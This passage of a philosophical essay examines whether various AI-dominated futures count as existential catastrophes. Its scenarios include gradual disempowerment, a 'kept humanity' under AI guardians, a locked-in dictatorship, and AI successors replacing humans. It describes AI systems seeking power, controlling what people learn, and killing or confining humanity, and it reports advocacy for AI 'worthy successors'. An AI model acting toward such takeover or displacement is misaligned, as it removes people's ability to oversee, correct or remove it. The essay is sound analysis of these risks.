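Luck's example shows that a loss of freedom may be worth accepting to prevent something worse, such as the destruction of all other sentient life. Sparrow could agree and still say the loss was very great. The comparison with parents also gives Luck less support than it might seem to, because good parents give up most of their power as their children grow up. Luck accepts that kindly domination may be permissible for children but not for adults, and he isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us. Even if it were, his argument would not justify everything the AI systems in kept humanity do. A ruler that gave people as much freedom as possible would let them change almost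 anything short of an atrocity.

Domination is also too common to count as an existential catastrophe by itself. Sparrow says that many women and many employees know what it is like to live under another person's whims, and most people in the past had rulers they could not effectively contest. But an employee may be able to leave, and a people may outlast its rulers. A definition based on domination therefore still has to require that the domination is permanent and covers nearly everyone. It also needs a threshold, since domination comes in degrees, as Luck notes.

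### Losing control without a takeover

Carlsmith's estimate covers AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, could happen even if no AI system sought power and each one did exactly what its user asked.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies, cultures and states serve human needs as well as they do. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to function. The researchers suspect the implicit influence matters more, though we barely notice it because we have never seen a society without it. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and around 60% of national income has gone to workers for more than a century.

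The process starts when AI systems become better or cheaper than people at most work. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that don't. People who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, so fewer people have the skills. As wages disappear, households have less to spend, so companies have less reason to produce what households want.

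States need citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. A state with AI police would not run the risk of officers refusing orders, and might be able to stop a protest before it began.

Culture has also depended on people to spread it. An ideology that badly harmed its followers tended to disappear when their community failed, but AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology however much it harmed humans.

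Kulveit and colleagues argue that these institutions may not keep each other in check, because influence can spread harm as easily as it can prevent it, as when tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. A remedy in one area can also put more strain on another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a later reply to objections, calls shifting the problem between systems in this way a shell game. States can regulate economies, and culture can influence states, but all of these systems are coming to rely less on humans at the same time.

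Kulveit and colleagues call the resulting loss of influence "effectively irreversible". They argue that in the past, institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they could not run without people. AI would remove that dependence. This is a good reason to think people would lose their usual way of regaining influence, but it doesn't rule out other ways, such as a change in the AI systems' goals.

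Kulveit and colleagues consider this outcome a catastrophe even if people live no worse than they do now, because humanity would lose the ability to direct economic resources towards its chosen ends. Citing Ord, they call this an enormous loss of potential. But they also doubt that people would stay comfortable. AI systems could outbid humans for land and energy until many people could no longer afford necessities, and the process could plausibly end in extinction. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who gives a 50% chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI in a way that leads to extinction. The blogger thezvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also thinks it unlikely that humans would survive for long.

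One reason to fear losing control is that powerless people tend to end up poor or dead. This fear gives us no reason to call kept humanity a catastrophe, because kept humanity is safe by definition. Someone who worries about losing control mainly for this reason should find kept humanity much less alarming than the futures that Kulveit and colleagues expect.

### Whether people would resist

*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that these scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. In them, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although people usually fight over changes this large. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause enough withdrawals to make it fail, and the expectation of powerful AI might similarly provoke mass movements or conflict long before the AI arrives. The slide towards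 disaster could then branch or reverse.

History offers some support for this objection. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents helped to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and that people have refrained from human cloning largely for ethical reasons. But few companies or countries lost much by giving up cloning. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist AI to lose out to those who don't, and if a country holds back, its most powerful rivals might be those whose citizens have the least say. The objection also concerns the period before people lose control, and resistance that could have prevented disempowerment might not be able to reverse it later.

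The forum post *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* questions the gradual disempowerment argument's starting assumption that institutions already serve people well enough to correct their own mistakes. If this assumption is wrong, the later steps of the argument need re-examining, and people may have less control to lose than Kulveit and colleagues suppose. They claim only that today's institutions are "fairly" well aligned with what people want.

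An economist might also object that people could stay rich and influential without working, as long as they owned shares and had trustworthy AI advisers to manage them. One reply is that owning something in name doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends the money. The example doesn't perfectly fit a gradual loss of control, since earlier kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a takeover.

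### What kind of control each argument needs

These writers would not all be satisfied by the same kind of control.

| Argument | What has to survive | Who has to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The ability to find out what is valuable and act on it | Any intelligent life from Earth |
| Adams | The freedom to carry on humanity's projects | People in each generation |
| Sparrow | The power to contest decisions and overthrow the ruler | The people who live under the ruler |
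| Luck | As much freedom as a rightly motivated ruler can allow | The people who live under the ruler |
| Carlsmith | Enough power to decide whether to share it with AI | Humanity, at least until it understands the choice |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Real influence over the economy, culture and states | Humans in general |

None of the six discusses all of the cases below, so some of the verdicts are inferences from what they write.

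### Handing over control willingly

If humans debated for decades and then freely voted to let AI systems govern permanently, the handover would fall outside Carlsmith's last premise, which covers only disempowerment that is "permanent and unintentional". He thinks sharing power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may even be the right path for humanity, provided we choose it on purpose and know what we are doing.

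Bostrom's argument counts more heavily against a permanent handover to AI systems, even one approved by vote. People can agree on a terrible choice, as his genie example shows, and a permanent handover removes the chance to find out later that it was a mistake. The handover may still be worth making if the AI systems are much better judges than humans, but the vote alone doesn't show that they are.

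Republicans hold that someone who freely sells themselves into slavery still has a master. Pettit's test, as Luck quotes it, is whether an agent can interfere without our "permission or control". The voters gave their permission once but could never withdraw it, and their descendants never gave it at all. This is also a problem for Carlsmith's condition. People born a thousand years after the vote would have exactly as much say as people whose ancestors had lost a war against the same AI systems. Every generation binds later ones to some extent, for instance through constitutions, but it usually leaves them a way to change what they inherit.

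Gradual disempowerment involves many willing handovers of control to AI. A manager buys an AI system because a competitor has one, and a minister takes its advice because it is usually right. Either could have refused and accepted some disadvantage, but neither chose a world in which humans have no influence. These handovers amount to the informed choice Carlsmith has in mind only if people at some point face the question of whether to give up human influence altogether and can realistically say no.

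### Control that people could take back

If humans could remove the AI systems whenever they wanted, they would not have lost control. A reversible handover also meets Sparrow's main condition, which is that people can overthrow whoever rules them. Bostrom's argument may even favour such a handover. If AI systems give better advice than humans do and people can dismiss them, humanity gains knowledge and keeps the option of taking back control.

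Whether a loss of control counts depends on how difficult and harmful it would be to reverse. Bostrom asks whether anyone can *feasibly* put a flawed future right, so a theoretical possibility is not enough. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that has made so many copies of itself that people could get rid of it only by an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. Many people might die as a result if their food and medicine depended on those computers.

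People can also lose the ability to take back control. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* describes a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, who argues that AI systems' greater efficiency leads people to delegate more, that their own abilities then decline, and that resistance becomes increasingly impossible. A legal right to dismiss the AI systems might therefore last for centuries after anyone could safely use it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much influence humans still have, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems mostly make. A more direct test of whether people can still manage without AI would be to run some institutions without it from time to time.

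### Governing a small share

If control matters only as a means, leaving people free but with only a small share of resources may still be an existential catastrophe. They could work out what is most valuable but could act on it only with that share, so they would lose most of the value of being able to choose unless the AI systems did something good with the rest.

If self-government matters in itself, the small free share looks much better. People today don't govern other galaxies, and if we learned that aliens had always owned them, we wouldn't conclude that we had never been free. Adams's project could also continue within the human share.

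Kulveit and colleagues might be less satisfied. They compare relative disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states. They say culture of this kind is not obviously bad but would leave humans far less able to steer its development. The comparison is imperfect, since those states make many of the laws that Indigenous peoples live under, whereas the AI systems in the small free share scenario leave the human part alone.

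For Sparrow, whether humans were free would depend on whether the AI systems could take the human share. With nearly all the resources, they probably could, and humans would then govern themselves only as long as the AI systems let them. But if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Assadi suspect, humans might be free. Sparrow would then have to judge two societies differently if only one could defend itself, even if both had the same laws and technology and no AI system ever interfered with either.

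Carlsmith briefly discusses a case in which humans cannot remove misaligned AI systems but manage to confine them or reach a compromise. Humanity then shares power without losing it entirely, so the case doesn't meet his premise about disempowering nearly everyone. He still thinks the situation would probably be dire, because AI systems with long-term goals would have reasons to keep increasing their power and many opportunities to do so. This worry doesn't apply to the small free share, which is permanent by stipulation.

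On the human-run plateau, people can change everything except how far their technology goes, so someone who values self-government in itself has little reason to call it a catastrophe. They have more reason to call the locked-in dictatorship one, because nearly everyone in it has a master, and for Sparrow it makes no difference whether the master is a machine or a human. Yet a few humans still decide the course of the future there, so a definition based only on whether "humanity" is in control would not count the dictatorship as a catastrophe. To count it, the definition has to treat control as lost unless most people have some share in it.

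## The view that a comfortable but limited human future is not a catastrophe

Some people would call the human-run plateau a success rather than a catastrophe. Suppose it lasts a billion years and nearly all of the $10^{16}$ people who live during it are glad to be alive. It seems strange to call this a failure just because there could have been $10^{32}$ lives instead.

Defenders of the view that a comfortable but limited future is not a catastrophe can argue that people lose nothing by never being born, that more happiness does not always add much value, or that humanity has no potential it ought to fulfil. Each argument is independent of the others, and one that defends a future in which humanity stops advancing may do little to defend one in which humanity is under the control of others.

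### People who never exist

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) imagines that we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Some people see nothing bad in this because they accept the strict person-affecting view that one outcome cannot be worse than another if it would be worse for no one, which Parfit calls the Narrow Telic Principle.

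This principle removes the usual case against kept humanity. Bostrom compares $10^{16}$ lives with $10^{32}$ and counts the missing lives as a loss, but on this principle nobody suffers that loss. Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, likewise thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Her reason doesn't apply to kept humanity, where people live safely and comfortably.

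Parfit thinks the principle is "deeply mistaken", though not obviously so. His main objection concerns choices that affect who will exist. Clare can either conceive a child now who will die of a disease at forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. The first child's life would be well worth living, and if Clare waited, that child would never exist. Conceiving now is therefore worse for no one, but most of us think she ought to wait.

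The same problem arises on a larger scale. An energy policy that greatly worsens life in later centuries also changes who meets whom, and therefore who is born. The people who die in the resulting floods would never have existed under a safer policy, so the principle implies that the harmful policy did not make things worse. After a takeover, everyone alive within a few generations would likewise owe their existence to it, and if their lives were poor but still worth living, it would have been worse for none of them. If this reasoning makes it acceptable to keep humanity in a limited state, it also makes a billion-year dictatorship acceptable.

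A defender could take a more moderate view, giving no credit for extra people but still wanting whoever exists to live as well as possible. Parfit separates the question of whether it would be better for more people to exist from whether it would be better for a fixed number of people to have better lives, and he finds it much harder to answer no to the second. A defender who takes this view can condemn the dictatorship without regretting the $10^{32}$ missing lives, but they still need a way to compare futures with different numbers of people, which Parfit says raises the hardest questions. On this view, kept humanity is a failure only if people could have had much better lives than the comfortable ones they get.

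### What people alive today could lose

Bostrom replies to person-affecting views by arguing that people in a mature civilisation could live almost without limit. This reply depends on whether anyone alive now will benefit. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) first supposes that nobody will. Sudden extinction would then deprive each of us of about forty years of life on average. He considers this loss very important but not overriding, because it is similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease.

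But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough in life extension in our time below 1%. Such a breakthrough might let some people alive today live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded minds. Even a 1% chance of this could matter more to them than everything else in their lives. An existential catastrophe would take that chance away, an enormous loss to people who already exist.

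This argument works only if additional life and resources keep benefiting the same person. Bostrom admits that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. He answers that advanced technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, and that it is unclear whether the benefits of these would fall off so sharply.

A blog post, *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019), adds two more possibilities. Long-lived aliens may already exist in distant galaxies, and a civilisation from Earth might reach and help them. A person's mind might also split into two, each continuous with the original. If both count as that person, the number of "existing" people could grow without limit, and the usual arguments from huge numbers would apply again, unless splitting is a kind of death. Both possibilities are much more speculative than life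 extension.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the stakes for existing people easier to calculate. He assumes that people alive now have forty years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, roughly 0.07%, they would have about 1,400 years left. Suppose that launching superintelligence has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once. It still increases average remaining life if

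$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds as long as $x$ is below about 97%.

These figures make the human-run plateau look worse. If technology stops before the medicine arrives, the people alive at the time lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life, or 97%. Someone who cares only about existing people could therefore call the plateau a drastic loss. But the loss falls only on the people alive when technology stops, because those born on the plateau centuries later would probably never have existed otherwise. If technology stops after the medicine arrives, even the first generation gets most of the benefit.

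Kept humanity may do better, because the AI systems could provide the medicine themselves. Suppose they do, but living under their control makes each year half as good as a year today. The 1,400 years are then worth 700 of ours, compared with the 40 we would have without superintelligence. Under a version of Bostrom's formula that allows for quality of life, a takeover that led to kept humanity would be better for existing people than never building superintelligence, even if it had a 94% chance of killing them. Bostrom's reply implies that existing people have an enormous stake in better technology, but they can benefit from it without controlling it.

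Few people would accept such a calculation as the whole of ethics. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom replies that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, though it may be one component of a more plausible view.

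A lot depends on how large a component it is. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for someone who adds up all future welfare, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. In the 2026 model, the best delay is usually less than ten years.

Existing people also care about what happens after they die, and Bostrom notes that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. A woman who spent her life fighting for democracy might regard kept humanity as a terrible defeat, even if she lived in it happily for a thousand years. But most people probably hope that their descendants will be safe and happy more than they hope that they will settle other galaxies, so these preferences count more against kept humanity than against the plateau.

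### A ceiling on value

Longtermism is the view that our effects on the far future should matter a great deal, or most of all, when we decide what to do. According to Tarsney and Thomas's *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020), its recent defences all appeal to the astronomical scale of the far future, which most plausibly comes from the number of people who might live in it. However, if the total value of a future has a ceiling, a civilisation already near it gains almost nothing by growing.

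In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi support this idea with a case called *Common-sense utopia*. In this future, a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and they choose among many cultures and communities. Science and technology advance safely, people settle conflicts by bargaining, and nature recovers. The alternative is a gamble with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of some even better future. It is hard to think of any future good enough to make us give up Common-sense utopia for this gamble.

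A ceiling would also help with some puzzles in decision theory. Cremer and Kemp describe one in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but if value has no ceiling, he can always promise enough days to make the deal look worthwhile. With a ceiling, no promise can make the deal worthwhile if the chance that he is telling the truth is small enough.

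MacAskill and Assadi describe a family of theories in which value is a function of total wellbeing that always rises but never passes an upper bound. One function they mention is tanh, which starts out almost as a straight line and then flattens towards 1. If we measure wellbeing as a number $N$ of good lives, we can write

$$V = \tanh\left(\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ sets roughly how many lives it takes to approach the ceiling. Kept humanity has $10^{16}$ lives. If Common-sense utopia lasts for a billion years and people live for a century each, it has $10^{18}$. A future with $10^{32}$ lives has a value of almost exactly 1 for every $K$ in the table. The last column gives the largest risk of extinction that would be worth taking to exchange kept humanity for that future.

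| $K$ | Value of kept humanity | Value of Common-sense utopia | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{15}$ | About 1 | About 1 | Almost none |
| $10^{17}$ | About 0.1 | About 1 | About 90% |
| $10^{20}$ | About 0.0001 | About 0.01 | About 99.99% |

The verdict on kept humanity depends almost entirely on $K$. Kept humanity has at least half the value of the best future only if $K$ is below about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$, and the idea of a ceiling gives no reason to think $K$ is that low.

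The intuition about the gamble doesn't settle whether such a future is a catastrophe either. Refusing a 99.9% risk shows only that we think Common-sense utopia has more than a thousandth of the value of the best future. This is true in every row of the table, including the one where kept humanity is worth a ten-thousandth. To show that a future is not a drastic loss, we would have to refuse much smaller risks, perhaps 50% or 10%. Many people would refuse those too, but Bostrom warns that our moral feelings respond poorly to very large numbers. We may be unable to feel the difference between $10^{16}$ and $10^{32}$ lives, whether or not that difference matters.

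People in common-sense utopia are comfortable, but they are also free, and their science and technology keep advancing. The human-run plateau has the freedom but not the technological progress, and in kept humanity AI systems decide what people may change. Someone who finds the utopia attractive could take away one feature at a time and ask when they would start to accept a risk of extinction to escape what was left. If they would accept a 30% risk to escape from kept humanity but not from the plateau, they care about more than how many people are happy.

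MacAskill and Assadi consider whether bounded value supports Dichotomy, their claim that the future will almost certainly have either close to no value or some particular very high value. If a fairly modest civilisation were near the ceiling, most futures without extinction would be about equally good. They don't think this works, because the ceiling would have to be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. If $K$ is $10^{17}$, kept humanity is a counterexample, because its value is close to neither 0 nor 1.

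A ceiling also makes the value of what we do depend on people we can't affect. If ancient societies or distant aliens have already brought the universe close to the ceiling, another billion happy people add very little. That seems absurd, since the happiness of those societies or aliens has nothing to do with how well our descendants live. And if the rest of the universe contains so much welfare that we can change the total only slightly, the part of the curve we can move along is almost straight, so someone who believes in a ceiling should act much like someone who doesn't.

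Suffering is the biggest problem for this defence. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in excruciating pain, and a technology that will either end their civilisation painlessly or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, we should use the technology only if the chance of enlarging the hell is below 10%. This seems plausible, and it suggests that there is no limit to how bad a future can be, even if there is a limit to how good it can be. There are about $10^{22}$ accessible star systems, so a universe devoted to suffering could be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as Common-sense utopia is good. Even a one in $10^{22}$ chance of such a universe would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation.

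MacAskill and Assadi treat this as a reason to doubt the theory, but someone who accepts the theory might prefer the human-run plateau to a civilisation that spreads through space, because people who can never leave Earth can't fill other star systems with suffering. Kept humanity offers no such protection, because AI systems control everything else and might use it badly.

### Whose ideal "potential" is

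Cremer and Kemp object to the standard itself, arguing that the field's most influential definitions come from what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. They think few people hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that such figures can't prove the ideal wrong, but the figures do make it a doubtful basis for speaking on behalf of humanity.

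Ord avoids defining the ideal. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk first, reaching what he calls existential security, and only then begin a Long Reflection about what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know whether our potential is safe before we have decided what it is. They also think Ord's examples imply an ideal. He counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an unrecovered collapse, but they say he doesn't explain why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should find that future abhorrent. They consider Bostrom's definition more honest in this respect because readers can see its transhumanist values and reject them.

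If humanity's "potential" covers every future still open to us, it includes futures full of genocide and war, as Maheshwari points out in *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*. Ord could limit it to good futures, but he would then have to say which ones are good. In a 2021 review of Ord's book, Martin Sand adds that humanity as a whole has no wishes for the future, unlike a person who dies young. He thinks Ord makes "potential" sound positive by projecting past progress forward, and then describes it in terms of technology such as solar collectors and travel to other stars.

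Ord also compares humanity to a young person with most of life still ahead. Maheshwari reports that the philosopher James Lenman questions whether human history has any goal that it would be tragic to miss. Whether humanity is now in its childhood or its old age depends on how much longer it lasts. Maheshwari suggests that Ord could answer that humanity's goal is to fulfil its potential, but she then asks how we would know when it had done so, or that it hasn't already. A defender of the plateau could say that a peaceful world of happy people would fulfil that potential.

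Cremer and Kemp also see a practical danger, citing Peter Singer and Torres. If a better chance of expanding beyond Earth can justify almost anything, people may give no weight to other values and present problems. Cremer and Kemp don't accuse most people who hold this view of wanting that result. They compare the situation to that of Marx, who never meant communism to justify brutal dictatorships, though Stalin used his ideas to do so.

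Defenders can answer the charge that their ideal is only about pleasure. Bostrom says the argument from scale also works for someone who values meaningful relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as one person's good life doesn't count for less because many others are living good lives too. He even allows some of the good, such as diversity, to level off as the population grows. But someone who believes in a ceiling on total value rejects the condition that each good life counts as much however many others there are, and so may many of the people Cremer and Kemp have in mind.

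Bostrom's argument for keeping our options open is a stronger reply. A mature civilisation could still choose a simple life on Earth, but a permanent plateau would leave later generations no choice. Cremer and Kemp accept that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options, but they doubt that we can protect all options without choosing between values. An option to develop dangerous technology differs from an option to live in a monastery, because a mistake with the technology could kill people who wanted nothing to do with it.

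The reply therefore gives us a reason not to close off technology forever, but it doesn't show that a world without further technology has failed. Cremer and Kemp's criticism also doesn't make it acceptable for humanity to live under a permanent master, however kind. People who reject Bostrom's ideal because they care about freedom or equality have their own reasons to object to that.

### Whether contentment is enough

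The people in kept humanity might insist that they have everything they want. Ord's desired dystopias, whose inhabitants approve of how they live, suggest that this would not rule out a catastrophe. Philosophers use the term *adaptive preferences* for wishes that people have adjusted to fit what they can get. For example, the fox in Aesop's fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People whom AI systems had kept for generations might likewise decide that self-government was never worth the trouble.

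AI systems could encourage humans to be content with a limited future without using mind control. MacAskill and Assadi describe a subtler method, in which future decision-makers control what they hear so that they never encounter an argument that might change their minds. AI systems could do this to the humans they keep, perhaps by leaving the history of democracy out of school lessons. Those humans might be sincerely content, but that would be poor evidence that they had lost nothing.

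An adapted wish isn't necessarily a mistake, though. A climber who can no longer walk may take up chess and become as happy as before, and it would be insulting to tell her that she isn't. Our own wishes have causes too. Cremer and Kemp note that the techno-utopian ideal closely resembles an ideology that began in Silicon Valley during the 1990s technology boom. Someone on the plateau could say that we want endless growth only because we grew up in societies that depend on it.

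It therefore isn't enough to show that something shaped a wish. A better test is whether people would keep the wish if they understood the alternatives and were free to choose them. The people on the plateau come fairly close to passing. They can read what earlier generations hoped for, argue about it, and teach their children something different, although they can't choose more technology. In kept humanity, the AI systems may control both what people learn and what they are allowed to change, and the systems' task would be easier if people never asked for more.

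How much the limits on such a future matter depends on what makes a life go well. For a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, happiness is worth the same whatever caused it. If welfare is getting what we want, AI systems could make people better off by teaching them to want less, which many would see as a reason to reject that theory. On objective list theories, some things are good for us whether or not we want them. If freedom and knowledge are on the list, people can be content and still lack something important.

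Even a hedonist might think that content people are missing a lot, because lives could be far better than any human life so far. As possible evidence, MacAskill and Assadi discuss a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This may mean that the best experiences are far above ordinary ones. They also offer a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a gamble with a 99.9% chance of ten neutral years and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. Most of us would probably take the guarantee, which suggests we don't believe the best possible experiences are a thousand times better than our own best moments.

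MacAskill and Assadi admit that we may just lack imagination. We didn't evolve to be happy, and it is easier to cause a human terrible pain than rapturous joy. Their explanation is that an animal can die within minutes and lose every chance to reproduce, but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of minds might be capable of joys as great as our worst pains are bad. They remain agnostic, which seems right, because we can't learn how much better lives could be from people's contentment, even if it can show that their lives are good.

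### Whether stagnation is bad in itself

A world that never discovers anything new may seem worse than one that does, even if people are equally happy in both. In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Adams includes "potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge" in the human project. On the human-run plateau, physicists might eventually need instruments that nobody can build, but mathematicians, historians and composers could carry on. In kept humanity, people could also do mathematics and take great pleasure in it, but they would probably only be proving results that the AI systems already knew, which would add nothing to existing knowledge.

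On Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt to technological progress must be bad because it comes too early, while abilities that could do a great deal of good are still out of reach. Halting can't be bad in itself, because a technologically mature civilisation would have almost nothing left to improve and, if it lasted a trillion years, would spend nearly all of them without further progress. Someone who thinks the missing abilities would add little to a happy life on Earth has no reason to agree that it is a catastrophe if a human-run civilisation stops early.

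We could value improvement for its own sake. Suppose that in one world people have excellent lives from the beginning, while in another they start out miserable and take a million years to catch up. If improvement mattered enough, the second world would be better, even though nobody in it is ever better off than people in the first. Yet few of us would choose the second world for our children. Progress may have some value in itself, but probably not enough to make a long and happy future without it a catastrophe.

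All this makes a plateau, where humanity stops growing, much easier to defend than kept humanity, where guardians decide what people may change. People also spend a long adulthood no longer growing, and nobody considers that a tragedy. We would worry more about an adult whose guardians still decided what she could change, even if she said she was happy.

The small free share is even easier to defend, since its people are free, keep developing, and don't need most of the universe to live well. Contentment can't justify the locked-in dictatorship, because most people in it live poorly. Only the strict principle that an outcome must be worse for someone to be bad could excuse what it does to later generations. For the successor world, the first question on a person-affecting view is what happens to the humans alive when the AI systems replace them. If those humans die against their will, the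 happiness of AI systems that didn't yet exist can't compensate them.

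## Whether flourishing successors would make up for a diminished humanity

The happiness of AI systems can't compensate the people they replace, but it might still make the future as a whole go well. Whether humanity would still have suffered an existential catastrophe depends on whose future has to go well. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves all use "humanity" broadly enough to include descendants who belong to another species.

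### Why the definitions don't stop at Homo sapiens

Bostrom includes all intelligent life from Earth in his definition because he sees no reason to think that the biological concept of a species matches what we have reason to value. Our distant descendants might be unable to interbreed with us, and so fail one common test of belonging to the same species, yet still have wonderful lives. Bostrom thinks such a change could be very desirable, depending on what we changed into.

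Greaves gives two reasons why the extinction of humans would be worse than the extinction of other species. Humans have a greater capacity for wellbeing than most animals, and only humans are intelligent enough to have developed technologies that greatly raise living standards, or to have any realistic prospect of settling other planets. AI systems might have both this capacity for wellbeing and this intelligence. Ord values our ability to respond to moral arguments, which new moral agents could share.

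If AI systems with good lives fill the universe, they may therefore realize most of humanity's potential, even if they killed every human first. Suppose they kill eight billion people who would each have lived another forty years. As a share of Bostrom's lower bound for biological life in the accessible universe, the loss is tiny:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9 \times 40}{10^{34}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-23}$$

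This doesn't make the killing acceptable. Bostrom suggests that if a small genocide is wrong and a large one is no less wrong, then killing everyone is presumably wrong too. The happiness of a conqueror's great-grandchildren doesn't excuse him for exterminating the people whose land they live on. Under these definitions, the AI systems could commit the worst wrong in history without causing an existential catastrophe. Keeping the humans in a reserve instead might also be wrong, but it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe either.

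### Successors who may feel nothing

A future run by AI systems could also lack consciousness, like Bostrom's wealthy civilisation of unconscious machines. Consciousness alone might not make such a future valuable. Bostrom also mentions a future with vast numbers of very happy minds that still lacks some other crucial ingredient, though he doesn't say what.

Greaves points out that a takeover by AI systems without sentience need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humans go extinct, because the systems might later create large numbers of other beings who flourish. But her own extinction definition would count this as a catastrophe if the last human died a thousand years before the machines created anyone, because intelligent and sentient life from Earth would have gone extinct prematurely, however well things went afterwards. The expected-value definition avoids this problem because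 it depends only on how good the future is likely to be. Greaves claims only that unconscious machines could create happy beings, and they would need some reason to do so.

Nobody knows how to tell whether an AI system is conscious, so any decision about successors would be a gamble. In the earlier numerical example, humanity's future had an expected value of 50, and a successor world with excellent AI lives was worth 80. Let $c$ be the probability that the successors are conscious, and suppose that their world is worth nothing if they aren't. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the successor world is an existential catastrophe if

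$$80c < 25$$

which means that $c$ is below about 31%. Two people could therefore agree about everything the AI systems would do, and even about the value of a happy machine, but disagree about whether to call the outcome a catastrophe because one gives machine consciousness a 20% chance and the other 50%.

### The advocates of a worthy successor

Some people hope that AI will replace us. The best-known organiser among them is the entrepreneur Daniel Faggella, who holds symposiums on what he calls a "worthy successor". Shapiro (2026) reports in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that Faggella believes we have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to share this view and, although he now disagrees, still finds the arguments compelling. He accepts, for instance, that nothing in science or engineering guarantees humans will always be superior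 to machines. This is probably right, but a machine could outperform us at everything and still have no experiences.

Few people argue that flourishing successors would make up for a diminished humanity. *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that about a hundred people attended one symposium. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes another, where the former congressman Brad Carson argued that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

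The economist Robin Hanson defends AI successors by appealing to evolution. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals but indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones, and that AI systems are literally our descendants. Darwinian selection works on anything that causes similar things to exist later, so a novel that inspires similar novels has descendants, although it depends on people to write them. Human evolution has been mostly cultural for hundreds of thousands of years. AI systems are inheriting nearly everything they can from our culture, and Hanson expects them to inherit more.

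One reader replied that people care about particular people and about humanity in general, but rarely about descendants simply because they are descendants. Hanson himself thinks the descendants most worth indulging include those who do the least harm to our other descendants. AI systems that displaced our grandchildren would do badly on this criterion, however much of our culture they preserved.

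The cosmologist Martin Rees makes consciousness a condition in his episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, which is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". The episode's description presents humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and a new form of intelligence. Carlsmith's episode has a milder title, which identifies the successor as a wiser civilisation powered by AI. Such a civilisation could still include humans.

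It can be hard to tell whether someone wants AI to replace humans or only wants AI to flourish as well. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* reports that in 2014 Elon Musk hoped we were "not just the biological boot loader" for AI. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. In October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, whom Torres quotes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Earlier that year, Zvi Mowshowitz had argued in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk would be satisfied as long as the AI systems were conscious and intelligent. Those properties are close to the two that Greaves looks for.

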